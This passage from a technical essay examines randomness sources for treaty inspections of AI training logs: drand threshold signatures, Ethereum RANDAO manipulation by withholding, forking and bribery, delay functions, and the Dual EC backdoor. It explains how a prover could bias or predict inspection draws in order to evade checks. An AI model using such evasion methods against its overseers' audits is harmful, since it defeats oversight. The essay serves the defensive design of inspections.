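Operators 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the key, because for each of the 101 possible keys, exactly one such curve passes through that key and their two shares.

To sign, the operators don't reveal their shares. Suppose the round number hashes to 10. Each operator multiplies its share by 10 and publishes the result, called a partial signature. Operators 1, 2 and 3 publish 34, 51 and 67, and anyone can combine these with the same weights as before:

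3 × 34 − 3 × 51 + 67 = 16

The combined value is 16, which equals 42 × 10 modulo 101, the signature that the whole key would have produced. Operators 3, 4 and 5 would publish 67, 82 and 96, which also combine to 16.

With numbers this simple, anyone could divide 16 by 10 and find the key. drand replaces the 10 with a point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a key is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way to work back from the result to the key. Cloudflare gives the test for a finished signature σ as

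*e*(*H*, *X*) = *e*(σ, *g*)

Here *H* is the point that the round number hashes to, *g* is a fixed public point, and the public key *X* is *g* multiplied by the private key. Multiplying either input of the function *e* by a given number has the same effect on the output. The two sides therefore match only if σ is *H* multiplied by the same private key.

In the example, whoever drew the curve knew the key. drand avoids this by having every operator draw its own random curve, send each of the others one share of it, and add up the shares it receives. The private key is the sum of all the operators' secrets, and nobody computes it. Operators also publish commitments to their curves, so a recipient can detect a false share.

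### Delaying a value without choosing it

Many signature schemes add a fresh random number to each signature, so a signer could make a million valid signatures for the same message and publish the one it liked best. The scheme drand uses, called BLS after its inventors Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, has only one valid signature for each message and key. When the operators generate the key, they also fix the value of every future round, although no one knows those values yet. An operator can then only send a correct partial signature or withhold it, because the others can detect and ignore a wrong one.

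An operator may be able to influence which key the group gets. But with fewer than *t* shares it can't compute the values a key will produce, so it can't aim for a useful key.

Fixed values also avoid the problem a shutdown of NIST's beacon would cause. drand stops when too few operators are working, but according to drand's *Concepts*, the operators later produce every missed round in order, each with the value it would have had anyway. Two states can therefore name a round and wait for it. The redraw problem returns only if they agree to use a different round when the first one is late.

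A formula links round numbers to times, so the states can name a round years ahead. On quicknet, the round for noon UTC on 1 January 2027 is number 35,333,812. The two sides would include that number and the network's public key in the statement they publish before the draw.

An operator that delays a value may still learn it first. drand's *Security Model* describes an attacker who knocks so many operators offline that the attacker's own partial signature is the last one needed. The remaining operators send theirs as usual, so the attacker can compute the value alone and decide when to release it. This does little harm for a training log, provided the prover committed before the round was due. It could be serious for a physical site, because the prover's side could learn which building the inspectors will visit and delay the beacon while clearing the building.

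### What *t* operators can do together

If *t* operators pool their shares, they can recover the private key and compute any future value. Quicknet produces about 10.5 million values a year, and a coalition could calculate all of next year's today. It couldn't change any of them, but a prover that knew the value for its draw in advance could keep altering its log until the draw missed every false segment.

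Outsiders could not detect this, because a signature is the same whether the operators made it on time or a coalition made it a year earlier. drand's older network includes the previous signature in each new message, but this gives no real protection, because a coalition with the key can compute the whole chain much faster than the network produces it (Romailler, 2023, *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*).

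The operators periodically replace their shares in a process called resharing, which also lets members join or leave. A thief who stole 11 shares before a resharing can't combine them with a twelfth stolen afterward. Resharing keeps the same private key so that users don't have to change the public key, but this means anyone who has already recovered the private key can still predict the beacon's output.

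Former members are also a risk. Shares from an earlier period still combine to give the same key, so if *t* members from that period kept theirs, they could recover the key even after they had all left. Operators are supposed to delete old shares, but outsiders can't confirm that they have, so only a new key removes this risk.

A software flaw can undermine the threshold too. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, McClurg (2025) describes a flaw in the June 2024 release that let an operator send key-management commands to the other operators' computers. A rogue operator could have repeatedly run resharings, removing members and accepting the new terms on behalf of those who remained, until its own computers were enough to recover the key.

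A League member found the flaw in February 2025 while writing a second implementation of drand, and the developers issued a fix the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, because many people would have noticed the removals immediately. But a state that exploited the flaw and was willing to be noticed would still have had the key.

A large enough quantum computer could compute the private key from the public one without help from operators. Cloudflare lists a quantum-resistant version of drand as future work.

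### The League in 2026

Public sources give different figures for how many organizations belong to the League. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gave 15 in July 2026. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* gives more than twenty and lists the countries of 24 partners, some of which may run only test nodes or relays.

| Country | Partners |
|---|---|
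| United States only | 6 |
| United States and other countries | 2 |
| Switzerland | 6 |
| China | 3 |
| Chile, France, Germany, Portugal, Singapore, South Africa, United Kingdom | 1 each |

The list may be out of date. Randamu (2025), the company that grew out of Protocol Labs' drand team, announced in July 2025 that a university in Barcelona had joined, but the list has no Spanish partner.

Neither site gives the current threshold. In October 2023 it was 12 of 22 nodes, and Romailler expected it to rise as members joined. drand's rules require it to be more than half the nodes. Quicknet publishes a value every three seconds, and the older network publishes one every 30 seconds.

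The service has been very reliable. drand's status page showed no downtime in the 90 days to 28 February 2026, and McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, claims 100% uptime for the main network up to the time of that post-mortem. The outage, which was not caused by an attack, stopped the League's test network for about 45 minutes. That network needed 7 of its 12 nodes to run. Two nodes had failed to complete the key generation, the operator of a third had not upgraded it, and someone had overwritten the key of a fourth by mistake. With only eight nodes left, connection problems during an update were enough to stop the network.

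Karma's funding plan, *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, schedules a resharing for every quarter of 2026. A resharing can fail without interrupting the beacon. According to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), a bug stopped one in December 2020, but the operators kept their old shares and continued to produce values.

It is not entirely clear who is responsible for the software. In 2025, Randamu described itself as drand's steward. By June 2026, Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* claimed that role for a Swiss association in Zug, which says it maintains drand and operates the League. Funding is modest. Filecoin has awarded grants of $120,000 for running and maintaining drand and $31,000 for relays and quarterly resharing. In 2025, McClurg was still looking for money for more security audits and had none to reward people who report bugs.

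The League can also close a network. In 2023 its members voted to shut down fastnet, an early version of quicknet with a technical fault. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, describes a plan to cut fastnet's nodes from 21 to 14 and its threshold from 11 to 8, and then to stop it and delete the shares. For the remaining months, eight operators together could have predicted its values. A draw that relied on a fastnet value from after the closure would never have taken place.

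### Filecoin's experience

Filecoin, a file storage network, was drand's first production user. It uses the beacon to choose which storage providers may add the next block to its ledger. The release notes for Lotus *v1.26.0*, a version of Filecoin's software, equate 120 of the network's time steps with one hour. Each step therefore lasts 30 seconds, which is about how long a chosen provider has to act on the draw.

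This is a lottery among providers rather than a check of their files. But a short deadline is just as useful in a storage check, because a provider that has deleted some of the data must not have time to rebuild it or fetch it from elsewhere before answering.

Filecoin has had to change beacons. It has used three drand networks, each with its own public key, according to a developer's comment on GitHub. On 16 September 2024, many Filecoin nodes stopped following the ledger because they "failed to verify beacon", and Pingoru's *Filecoin incident* (2024) records that the problem lasted more than two hours. That record doesn't establish the cause, and drand may have been working normally. Parties to an inspection should rehearse the verification before the draw and keep the old public keys so that they can recheck past samples.

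### Membership that two rivals could accept

China would have good reason to reject the present League for inspections agreed with the United States. Suppose that each of the 24 listed partners ran one node and the threshold was 13, the lowest that drand allows. The three Chinese partners together could not predict the beacon's values or stop it from producing them. The eight partners based in the United States, together with those in Britain, France, Germany and Portugal, would hold 12 shares, one fewer than the 13 needed to reconstruct the key. An organization's location doesn't prove that its government controls it, but a state that plans for the worst would probably group the partners this way.

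Because drand is open source, the two states could set up their own network. If each chose five operators and they agreed on seven neutral ones, the network would have 17. It would take *t* operators to predict the values and 18 − *t* to stop the beacon, so a higher *t* would make the values harder to predict but the beacon easier to stop.

| Threshold | Operators needed to predict | Operators needed to stop | Neutrals one state must win over to predict | Neutrals one state must win over to stop |
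|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (too low for drand's rules) | 6 | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 | 13 | 5 | Impossible without the rival's operators | 0 |
| 17 | 17 | 1 | Impossible without the rival's operators | 0 |

Prediction is a worse danger than a stoppage, because it is invisible and lasts as long as the key does. A stoppage is obvious and delays the value without changing it. A threshold of 13 therefore looks best for training logs, since one state could not predict the draw even if it bribed every neutral operator.

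The drawback is that either state could stop the beacon by withholding its five operators' partial signatures. It would also see the value first, since it could combine those signatures with the 12 from everyone else. The agreement should treat a long silence from the prover's operators as a failed inspection. Each partial signature can be checked separately, so the states would know whose were missing, but not whether the cause was a fault or deliberate.

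For sites that the prover could clear out, 12 may be the better threshold. If one state's five operators withheld their signatures, the other 12 could still finish the round, so that state would need help from a neutral operator to gain time. But a state that won over all seven neutrals could predict every draw.

These figures assume that the neutral operators are independent of the states. The League accepts applications through an online form, which would be too loose for a treaty because a state could sponsor several organisations that appear independent. Each state would need a veto over the choice of neutral operators. The states should also generate a fresh key, so that no former League member holds a share of it, and use at least two separately written versions of the software, so that one flaw can't expose every operator.

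They would also have to control later changes of membership. At least *t* existing operators must cooperate in a resharing, and they can pass the key to an entirely different group without changing the public key. A threshold of 13 would require at least one operator from each state to take part, but with a threshold of 12, one state's operators and all seven neutrals could hand the beacon to a new group without the other state's consent.

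## Ethereum's RANDAO, the last-revealer problem and delay functions

A network like drand needs neutral operators that both states accept. If two states can't agree on any, they have to make the draw between themselves, and the side that reveals its number last can back out if it dislikes the result. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, faces this problem every few minutes. Its computers jointly produce a random value, called RANDAO, which determines which of them will add the next blocks to its ledger. Researchers have worked out how much a cheat could gain there, and several proposed remedies would also suit inspections.

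### Tossing a coin by telephone

The computer scientist Manuel Blum described the basic method in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). Alice and Bob have divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss a coin for the car. With a modern hash function, they could do it like this:

1. Alice picks a random bit (0 or 1), adds a long random string, and sends Bob the hash of both.
2. Bob picks a random bit and tells Alice what it is.
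3. Alice reveals her bit and the string, and Bob checks them against the hash. If the two bits are equal, Alice gets the car. Otherwise Bob does.

Bob has to choose without knowing Alice's bit, and Alice can't change her bit afterward. But Alice learns the result after step 2, and Bob learns it only in step 3. If she has lost, she can hang up and claim the line failed. If Bob then tosses a coin on his own to decide the result, Alice wins half of the first tosses and half of the repeats, or 75% overall.

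Extra rounds of messages can shrink this advantage but can't remove it, as Richard Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty* (1986). In any two-party protocol with *r* rounds, at least one side can bias the result by an amount at least proportional to 1/*r* just by following the protocol and stopping at the right moment. The same is true of larger groups when half or more of the members cheat together.

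In the proof, each side always has a fallback result, which it would announce if the other side quit. Before the first message, the two fallback results are unrelated, so they agree half the time. By the end they must always agree, so at least one message must raise the probability of agreement by an amount proportional to 1/*r*. One side then knows more about the result than the other, and can quit if it dislikes what it sees.

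Cleve's theorem covers protocols that have no outside source of randomness and in which, if one side quits, the other must still announce a result. It also assumes that each side can do any feasible amount of computing between messages, with no deadline. An agreement can therefore avoid the problem by bringing in an honest majority of outsiders, as drand does, or by making each side decide whether to quit before it has time to compute the result. It can also leave the bias in place and punish anyone who quits.

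### How RANDAO works

Ethereum's validators are computers whose owners deposit ("stake") currency that they can lose for some kinds of misbehavior. The network divides time into 12-second slots and groups 32 slots into an epoch of 6.4 minutes. It assigns each slot to one validator, which may propose a block.

Each block contains the proposer's signature on the current epoch number. The network hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running RANDAO value using XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The value at the end of an epoch determines the proposers for the epoch after next, and a validator's chance of selection is proportional to its stake.

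Ethereum uses BLS signatures, as drand does, so each validator has only one valid contribution per epoch. An earlier design ensured this with what *Randomness*, a chapter of the online Ethereum guide eth2book, calls a "hash onion". A validator would hash a secret number thousands of times, register the final hash as a commitment, and reveal one earlier layer with each block. Signatures made this unnecessary because a validator's public key already commits it to every future contribution.

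A proposer's only choice is whether to publish its block or withhold it. If it withholds the block, it loses the reward, and RANDAO keeps its previous value. Suppose that the value is 0110 before the last two slots of an epoch, and that one owner controls both, with contributions 1010 and 0011. The owner can choose from four results:

- 0110, by withholding both blocks
- 1100, by publishing only the first
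- 0101, by publishing only the second
- 1111, by publishing both.

Whoever controls the last *t* slots can choose among 2^*t* results. An earlier proposer can also withhold its block, but it can't predict the effect because honest proposers after it have not yet added their signatures.

### Using RANDAO for a spot check

Two states could agree to draw segments of a training log with the RANDAO value at the end of a named epoch. If the prover secretly owned validators, each result it could choose from would amount to a redraw. For the log with 50 false segments in 1,000, the effect would be:

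| Final slots the prover controls (*t*) | Possible draws | Escape probability with 60 segments opened | Segments to open to bring escape back to 4.6% | Chance of holding these slots with 28% of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.6% | 60 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 9.0% | 74 | 28% |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 87 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 32 | 78% | 128 | 0.17% |
| 10 | 1,024 | nearly 100% | 195 | 0.0003% |

A share of 28% is about what Lido, the largest staking pool, held in early 2025. A prover of that size would usually control no final slots or only one, so its average escape probability would rise only from 4.6% to about 7%. The verifier could offset this by opening a few more segments. However, the last column assumes that the prover has not influenced earlier epochs. A prover can use each epoch's result to get better slots in a later one, so its escape probability could be higher than the column shows.

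### How much manipulation can gain

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) calculated the best strategy for an owner who wants to propose as many blocks as possible and manipulates RANDAO only by withholding blocks. The calculation sets the blocks lost now against those gained later and includes the value of holding final slots again. An owner with 20% of the stake could propose 20.68% of all blocks, and one with 5% could propose 5.048%.

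Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues, in *Forking the RANDAO*, added a way to remove other people's contributions. Suppose the attacker holds slot 30, an honest validator holds the last slot, 31, and the attacker also holds slot 0 of the next epoch. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker builds a block in slot 30 but keeps it secret. Its own validators vote for this block.
2. The honest validator sees nothing in slot 30, so it attaches its block to the one from slot 29. The attacker's validators ignore this block and vote for the secret one again.
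3. In slot 0, the attacker publishes the secret block with a new block attached to it. The network now has to choose between two branches.

Ethereum follows the branch with more votes and adds a bonus of 0.4 of a slot's votes for a block that arrives on time. If the attacker has a share α of the stake, its branch has 2α + 0.4 of a slot's votes and the honest branch has 1 − α, so the attacker wins if α is at least 0.2. The network then discards the honest block, along with its contribution to RANDAO.

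Before it sees the honest contribution, the attacker has to decide whether to hide its block. In slot 0, it can still abandon the hidden block if the honest contribution gives a better result. It can therefore manipulate the RANDAO value even though an honest validator holds the last slot.

| Share of the stake | Share of blocks by withholding alone | Share of blocks by withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|
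| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |
| 40% | 42.62% | 47.49% |

Nagy and colleagues also looked for manipulation on the live network between September 2022 and October 2024 and found no statistically significant traces. Lido held at least one final slot in tens of thousands of epochs. On 12,883 occasions it published all its final blocks even though withholding at least one would have earned it more. In the 80 epochs where it missed a final block, its validators later received 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected from its stake.

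This is good evidence that the large pools weren't systematically manipulating RANDAO to earn more blocks, but weak evidence about anyone with a different aim. A prover that withheld one block to change one inspection draw would leave a single missed slot and no unusual run of luck afterward, which the statistical tests could not distinguish from an ordinary network failure.

An investigator also could not work out which draw the prover had avoided, because that requires the signature the prover never published. If an owner controls the last *k* slots and misses *n* of them, outsiders can reconstruct only 2^(*k*−*n*) of the 2^*k* results the owner could choose from. Forking leaves better evidence because the discarded block was public, so anyone can compute what RANDAO would have been if that block had been kept.

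### Aiming at one slot

An inspection draw is a single event at a known time. *Slot a la carte* (Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy, 2025) considers a similar case, in which an attacker wants one particular future slot, perhaps because it expects a very valuable transaction then. The attacker waits for an epoch in which it holds useful slots near the boundary, then picks RANDAO values that give it useful slots again in each following epoch until the target arrives.

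According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a forum post that summarizes simulation results, validators that temporarily pooled 33% of the stake could secure the target slot 99.5% of the time. A pool with 28% would succeed 65% of the time. Nobody is known to have carried out the attack.

During the attack, the 28% pool would have an average of 24 RANDAO values to choose from in each epoch. A prover with 24 values to choose from at the inspection draw would have about a 68% chance of escaping, compared with 7% for an unprepared pool of the same size. On average, the attacker would give up only 1.1 of its own slots and discard 0.5 honest ones, and these losses are easy to mistake for network trouble.

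### Why fees understate a state's motive

Most of this research measures the attacker's gain in blocks. In a typical example from Reynouard's *Pseudo-MDPs* (2026), an attacker would receive two slots in a later epoch if it publishes its block and five if it withholds it. Withholding loses one block and gains three, for a net gain of two. If withholding gained one block or less, a profit-seeking owner would publish.

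Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, argue that the number of blocks is only a rough guide to what a proposer earns. (MEV is the extra income a proposer can make by choosing and ordering transactions.) They modeled a case where controlling five or more blocks in a row brings a bonus worth ten blocks, for example because it lets the proposer distort a price that other programs rely on. An owner with 30% of the stake could then earn about 10% more by manipulating RANDAO than by playing honestly, compared with just under 5% more if all blocks had equal rewards. The bonus is illustrative, not estimated, but the calculation shows that manipulation becomes more attractive when some draws are worth much more than others.

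For a state hiding a forbidden training run, one draw could matter more than all the fees its validators will ever earn. It would give up several blocks to change that draw and accept the loss of its favorable slots afterward. The absence of profitable manipulation in ordinary epochs is therefore weak evidence that no one would manipulate an epoch that decides an inspection.

The state might not even need validators of its own. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote a program that auctions control of RANDAO. An owner of final slots reveals its contributions in advance, and bidders offer money for particular combinations of published and withheld blocks. The owner carries out the combination with the highest total bids and collects the money by proving which slots it missed. Ethereum does not confiscate stake for any of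 this.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also describe a program that buys validators' votes for a fork. They calculate that bribes of less than 0.09 ether, about $334 at the time, could be enough if validators do whatever pays best. They allow for bribers with motives outside the network, such as a prover facing an inspection. A public auction would alert the verifier, who could then bid for a different draw, so a prover would probably prefer to pay a validator privately.

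### Functions that take time

A delay function addresses the last-revealer problem by hiding the result from everyone until it is too late to back out. The participants combine their contributions as before, but the draw is the output of a long computation on the combined value. The last participant has to decide whether to contribute before it can finish computing the result of either choice.

The computation has to consist of steps that nobody can do in parallel, or a state could finish early by using more chips. Repeated squaring is the standard choice. Take a number *x* and a modulus *N*, which is the product of two large primes, and square *x* over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by *N*. After *T* squarings the result is

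*y* = *x*^(2^*T*) mod *N*

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one. With *N* = 11 × 23 = 253, *x* = 3 and *T* = 10, the successive results are 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108 and 26, so *y* is 26. A real delay function would use a modulus of about 2,000 bits or more and billions of squarings.

The result would be of little use if every observer had to repeat the whole computation to check it. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch introduced the term verifiable delay function (VDF) in 2018 for functions that are slow to compute but quick to check. Benjamin Wesolowski designed a short proof for repeated squaring, which works like this:

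1. The person who computed *y* announces it.
2. The checker picks a random prime, ℓ. Suppose it is 7.
3. The person divides 2^*T* by ℓ. Here 1,024 = 146 × 7 + 2, so the quotient is 146 and the remainder is 2. The proof, π, is *x* raised to the power of the quotient, and 3^146 mod 253 is 234.
4. The checker works out the remainder, which is easy even for an enormous *T*, and tests whether π^ℓ times *x*^remainder equals *y*. Here 234^7 is 31 and 3^2 is 9, and 31 × 9 = 279, which leaves 26.

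The work of checking hardly grows with *T*. In practice, the prime comes from a hash of *x*, *y* and *T*, so everybody can check the same published proof. This is the Fiat–Shamir transformation again, and the hash must likewise include every value that the person making the proof could still change. To pass with a wrong *y*, a cheat would have to extract an ℓ-th root modulo *N*, which nobody knows how to do without the factors of *N*.

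The one exception is that if π proves *y*, then *N* − π proves *N* − *y*. In the example, 19 is an equally good proof that the answer is 227. If the draw came directly from *y*, whoever published the result could choose between two draws, which would raise the escape probability to the same 9.0% as before. Treating *y* and *N* − *y* as the same result, for example by always using the smaller, removes this choice.

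### How long the delay must be

Suppose that the prover has *w* seconds between learning everyone else's contribution and the deadline for its own. An ordinary computer needs *D* seconds to compute the delay function, but the prover has special hardware that is δ times as fast and needs only *D*/δ. The prover can't choose between draws if it is still computing when the deadline passes, so the delay must satisfy

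*D* > δ × *w*

In an example from eth2book, a device takes 20 seconds to compute the delay function, and the fastest possible machine would take 5. A participant with fewer than 5 seconds to decide couldn't learn the result in time, even with the fastest machine. More machines would let an attacker compute many possible results at once, but wouldn't produce any single result sooner.

On Ethereum, an attacker with the last five slots of an epoch has up to a minute to decide whether to reveal. If its hardware is four times as fast, the delay has to exceed four minutes. If the attacker somehow controlled every slot in the epoch, the delay would have to exceed 25.6 minutes.

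Two states could set any submission window. If they had an hour to submit their numbers and one side might compute ten times faster, the delay would have to exceed ten hours. A ten-second window would require a delay of just over 100 seconds, but a brief network fault could then make an honest side miss the deadline. The rule is weak because δ is a guess about the other side's secret hardware. If the agreement assumed ten and the real figure is 20, the prover can finish halfway through the window and still choose what to submit.

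A delay function also gives the faster side a head start. If the prover is faster by a factor of δ, it knows the draw after *D*/δ, while everyone else waits for *D*. With a ten-hour delay and a tenfold advantage, it could know the draw nine hours before the verifier. As with a late drand value, this is harmless for a committed log, but it could give the prover time to clear a site. Delay functions are therefore a poor choice for selecting sites unless the delay is very short.

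### Sloth and Unicorn

Arjen Lenstra and Wesolowski had proposed a similar arrangement in 2015, in *A Random Zoo*. Their slow function, Sloth, repeatedly takes square roots modulo a large prime, with a simple scrambling step between roots. Finding a root is much slower than checking one. For example, a square root of 13 modulo 23 is 13^6, which takes several multiplications to work out as 6. Checking that answer takes one multiplication, since 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. With a prime of 2,000 bits, finding each root takes roughly 2,000 multiplications.

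Unicorn is a procedure for using Sloth in public. The organizer accepts contributions, such as tweets, from anyone until a deadline, then publishes a hash of the collection and runs Sloth on it. Someone who sends an unpredictable tweet just before the deadline can be confident that nobody steered the result, because nobody had time to compute it between seeing that tweet and the deadline.

Unicorn needs no commitments, so participants have nothing to reveal later and cannot gain by withholding it. Two states could do the same by openly exchanging random numbers before a deadline. Sloth's drawback is that its checking time grows with the delay, because checking requires one squaring for every root. The checking time of Wesolowski's later proof hardly grows with the delay.

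### Who knows the factors

Sloth uses a public prime, so no secret would make it faster, but repeated squaring is faster for anyone who knows the factors of its modulus. If the modulus is 253, someone who knows that it is 11 × 23 can divide the exponent 1,024 by 10 × 22 = 220 and use only the remainder, 144. With a real modulus, this replaces billions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications. Knowing the factors also makes it easy to forge Wesolowski's proof for a wrong result, so a prover that knew them could choose the draw without the verifier's quick check revealing it.

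The modulus therefore has to come from a source that both states trust. RSA Laboratories, an American company, once published large moduli as a factoring challenge and said it had destroyed the factors, but a rival state would have to trust that claim. Cryptographers have designed ceremonies in which many participants generate a modulus together, and nobody learns the factors unless all of them collude. The cryptocurrency Chia avoids the problem by doing its squaring in a class group, a mathematical structure that anyone can set up from public numbers.

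Two states could also each supply a modulus and run the draw through both in turn, hashing in the original input again before each run. Each state could skip the part using its own modulus but would still have to wait for the part using the other's. Neither should accept the short proof for the rival's modulus, because the rival could forge it, so each would have to repeat the squarings for that modulus itself.

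### Attacks on delay functions and Ethereum's change of plan

Ethereum's developers intended to add a delay function to RANDAO and run it on specialized hardware. Only one honest device would have to be working at any time, because it could publish the result for everyone else to check. One candidate function was MinRoot, which resembles Sloth and repeatedly takes fifth roots in a large finite field.

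*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024), by Biryukov, Fisch, Wesolowski and colleagues, showed that parallel computing could speed up root-taking functions of this kind, including MinRoot and a variant of Sloth. The attacks need enormous numbers of processors, but a delay function is supposed to resist even attackers who have them. The results don't apply to repeated squaring with an unknown factorization, although a large quantum computer could find the factors.

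According to eth2book, there is no active plan to build a delay function into Ethereum, and research on how hard one is to construct has made the prospect more remote. In 2026, Alpturer and colleagues still describe RANDAO as open to manipulation by withholding. Ethereum can tolerate this because a small bias in who proposes blocks doesn't break the network. However, eth2book points out that the bias could be a bigger problem for a large lottery that used the same random value. An inspection draw is closer to that lottery than to the selection of block proposers.

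### Delays and money

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, ask how long a delay has to be to make an attack unprofitable. In their basic model, an attacker who finishes early wins a prize *V* and pays *c* dollars for each second of computing. With speed advantage δ, the attack costs *cD*/δ, so it stops being worthwhile when

*D* ≥ δ*V* / *c*

They assume a threefold advantage and a cost of five cents a second. A prize of $10 then requires a delay of ten minutes, and a prize of $100 requires 100 minutes. They conclude that the delays of two to five seconds in some proposed designs are insecure.

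This formula gives the delay at which knowing the result early stops being profitable, while the timing rule gives a delay that prevents anyone from choosing the result, however much they would gain. The formula is unworkable for inspections. If escaping detection were worth a billion dollars to a state, it would require a delay of about 1,900 years. The timing rule would still require a delay of only the window multiplied by the speed advantage, and it would protect a committed log just as well.

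### Penalties and the order of reveals

The simplest response to withholding is to make it expensive. Alpturer and colleagues tested a fine for blocks missed near the end of an epoch. The fine is larger for later slots and when several misses occur together. Missing only the last slot costs 1.125 times a base amount, missing only the eighth from the end costs 0.141 times, and missing all of the last eight costs nine times. Careful small owners, who miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, would therefore pay little. For stakes of 5% to 10%, the only range they tested, a large enough base fine made honest play close to the best strategy.

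They also found that longer epochs reduce the gain from manipulation but don't eliminate it. Neither measure would do much against a state that cares about a single draw.

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) combines deposits with a random order of reveals. Each participant hashes a secret number twice and submits the double hash. Everyone then reveals the single hash, and a hash of all those values determines the order in which participants must reveal their numbers. A cheating prover can't arrange to be last, but it may be last by chance. If it is one of ten participants, its escape probability rises only from 4.6% to about 5%. With two participants, it is last half the time, and its escape probability rises to 6.8%.

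The last participant to reveal a single hash can also work out the order before deciding whether to continue, so the problem partly moves to an earlier step. Lee and Gee leave rigorous proofs and a full economic analysis to future work.

With only two states, it makes more sense to choose deliberately who reveals last. In Blum's coin toss, only Alice learns the result early, so the verifier could take Alice's part. It sends the hash of its number, the prover replies openly with its own, and the verifier then reveals its number. The prover gains nothing by quitting, because it doesn't know the draw until the verifier reveals it. The verifier could still quit in the hope that a new draw would include a segment it wants to see, but the agreement could make it forfeit the inspection for quitting.

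This order is dangerous if the prover's spies can steal the verifier's number before the prover replies. The prover could then grind, trying different numbers of its own until the draw missed every false segment.

The reverse order removes that danger. The prover hashes a secret number and submits the hash along with the Merkle root of its log. The verifier then generates its own number and sends it at once, so no one can steal it before the prover commits. The prover learns the draw first and can refuse to reveal, so the agreement has to treat refusal as a violation. An honest prover with a computer fault can reveal late without changing the draw, because the hash has already fixed its number. It can also leave sealed copies of the number with a neutral party in case it loses the original. Between states with capable intelligence services, this order looks like the better choice.

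The penalty for refusing must be as severe as the penalty for a false log. Otherwise a prover that foresaw a bad draw would claim to have lost its number, which looks less damning than a proven forgery. If the states doubt that they would enforce such a rule, they can use a timed commitment, which Dan Boneh and Moni Naor proposed in 2000. The prover locks its number in a puzzle that the verifier can solve by a long run of repeated squaring, and proves in advance that the puzzle contains the right number. If the prover then refuses to reveal the number, the verifier solves the puzzle and opens the segments that the original draw selected.

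## Suspect random number generators: Dual_EC_DRBG and RDRAND

If the verifier generates its number only after the prover has committed, spies can't steal the number beforehand, but the prover may still be able to predict it. Most computers collect a little physical randomness, for example from electrical noise, and stretch it into a long stream of numbers with a fixed calculation called a pseudorandom generator. The generator keeps an internal state, and anyone who learns that state can calculate the numbers that follow. If the prover's government designed the generator or secretly altered it, it may know in advance which segments the verifier will draw.

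In 2012, an intruder altered commercial security equipment by changing one number in its random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

### The two points in Dual EC

Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve and, like drand's signatures, relies on the fact that multiplying a point by a secret number is practically impossible to reverse. The generator has two fixed public points, *P* and *Q*, and its state is a secret number *s*. At each step it calculates

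output = *x*(*sQ*)

next state = *x*(*sP*)

where *x* means the first of a point's two coordinates. It drops the first 16 bits of the output and releases the other 240.

The output alone doesn't reveal *s*. But suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), that person can reconstruct the point *sQ* from one output and multiply it by *d*:

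*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the next state, so they can calculate every later output. The 16 missing bits leave at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

For a small example, let the curve be *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2, with coordinates computed modulo 17, and let *Q* = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, so *P* = 3*Q* = (10, 6). If the state is 5, then 5*Q* = (9, 16) and the output is 9. The next state is 3, because 5*P* = (3, 16). An attacker who sees the 9 finds the two points on the curve with that first coordinate, (9, 1) and (9, 16). Multiplying them by *d* gives (3, 1) and (3, 16). Both give 3 as the next state, so the attacker can predict the next output, *x*(3*Q*) = 10.

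Anyone could find *d* by trial and error on a curve this small. The curve that Dual EC normally uses has about 2^256 points, so nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*. But whoever chooses the points can pick a secret number, multiply *P* by it to get *Q*, and easily derive *d* from that number. An honest designer can avoid suspicion by deriving *Q* from the hash of a published text, because then nobody knows how the two points are related.

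### What one published draw gives away

Suppose the verifier uses Dual EC to make a 256-bit seed for an inspection and publishes the seed afterward so that other treaty members can recompute the sample. The seed contains the 240 bits of one output and the first 16 bits of the next. A prover that knows *d* tries all 65,536 values of the 16 bits missing from the first output and checks each against the 16 bits from the second, which usually leaves one or two candidates.

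The prover can predict the next sample from each remaining possibility. Even if it is left with two predictions, it can put its 50 false segments outside both samples and escape every time. The verifier waits for the commitment before drawing, as it should, but the generator has already fixed the draw. The prover can't run the calculation backward, so it learns nothing about earlier draws.

Publishing only the segment numbers could be enough. Suppose the device reads the output ten bits at a time and discards any value above 999. If it draws 24 segment numbers without discarding a value, which happens about 57% of the time, listing them in the order drawn reproduces a whole output. Hashing the output before using it prevents this, because an attacker can't recover the raw output from the hash.

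The verifier can also feed unpredictable input into the generator's state before each draw, which the standard allows. Fifty rolls of an ordinary die add about 129 bits, far too many to guess. The time on the computer's clock adds much less.

### From standard to withdrawal

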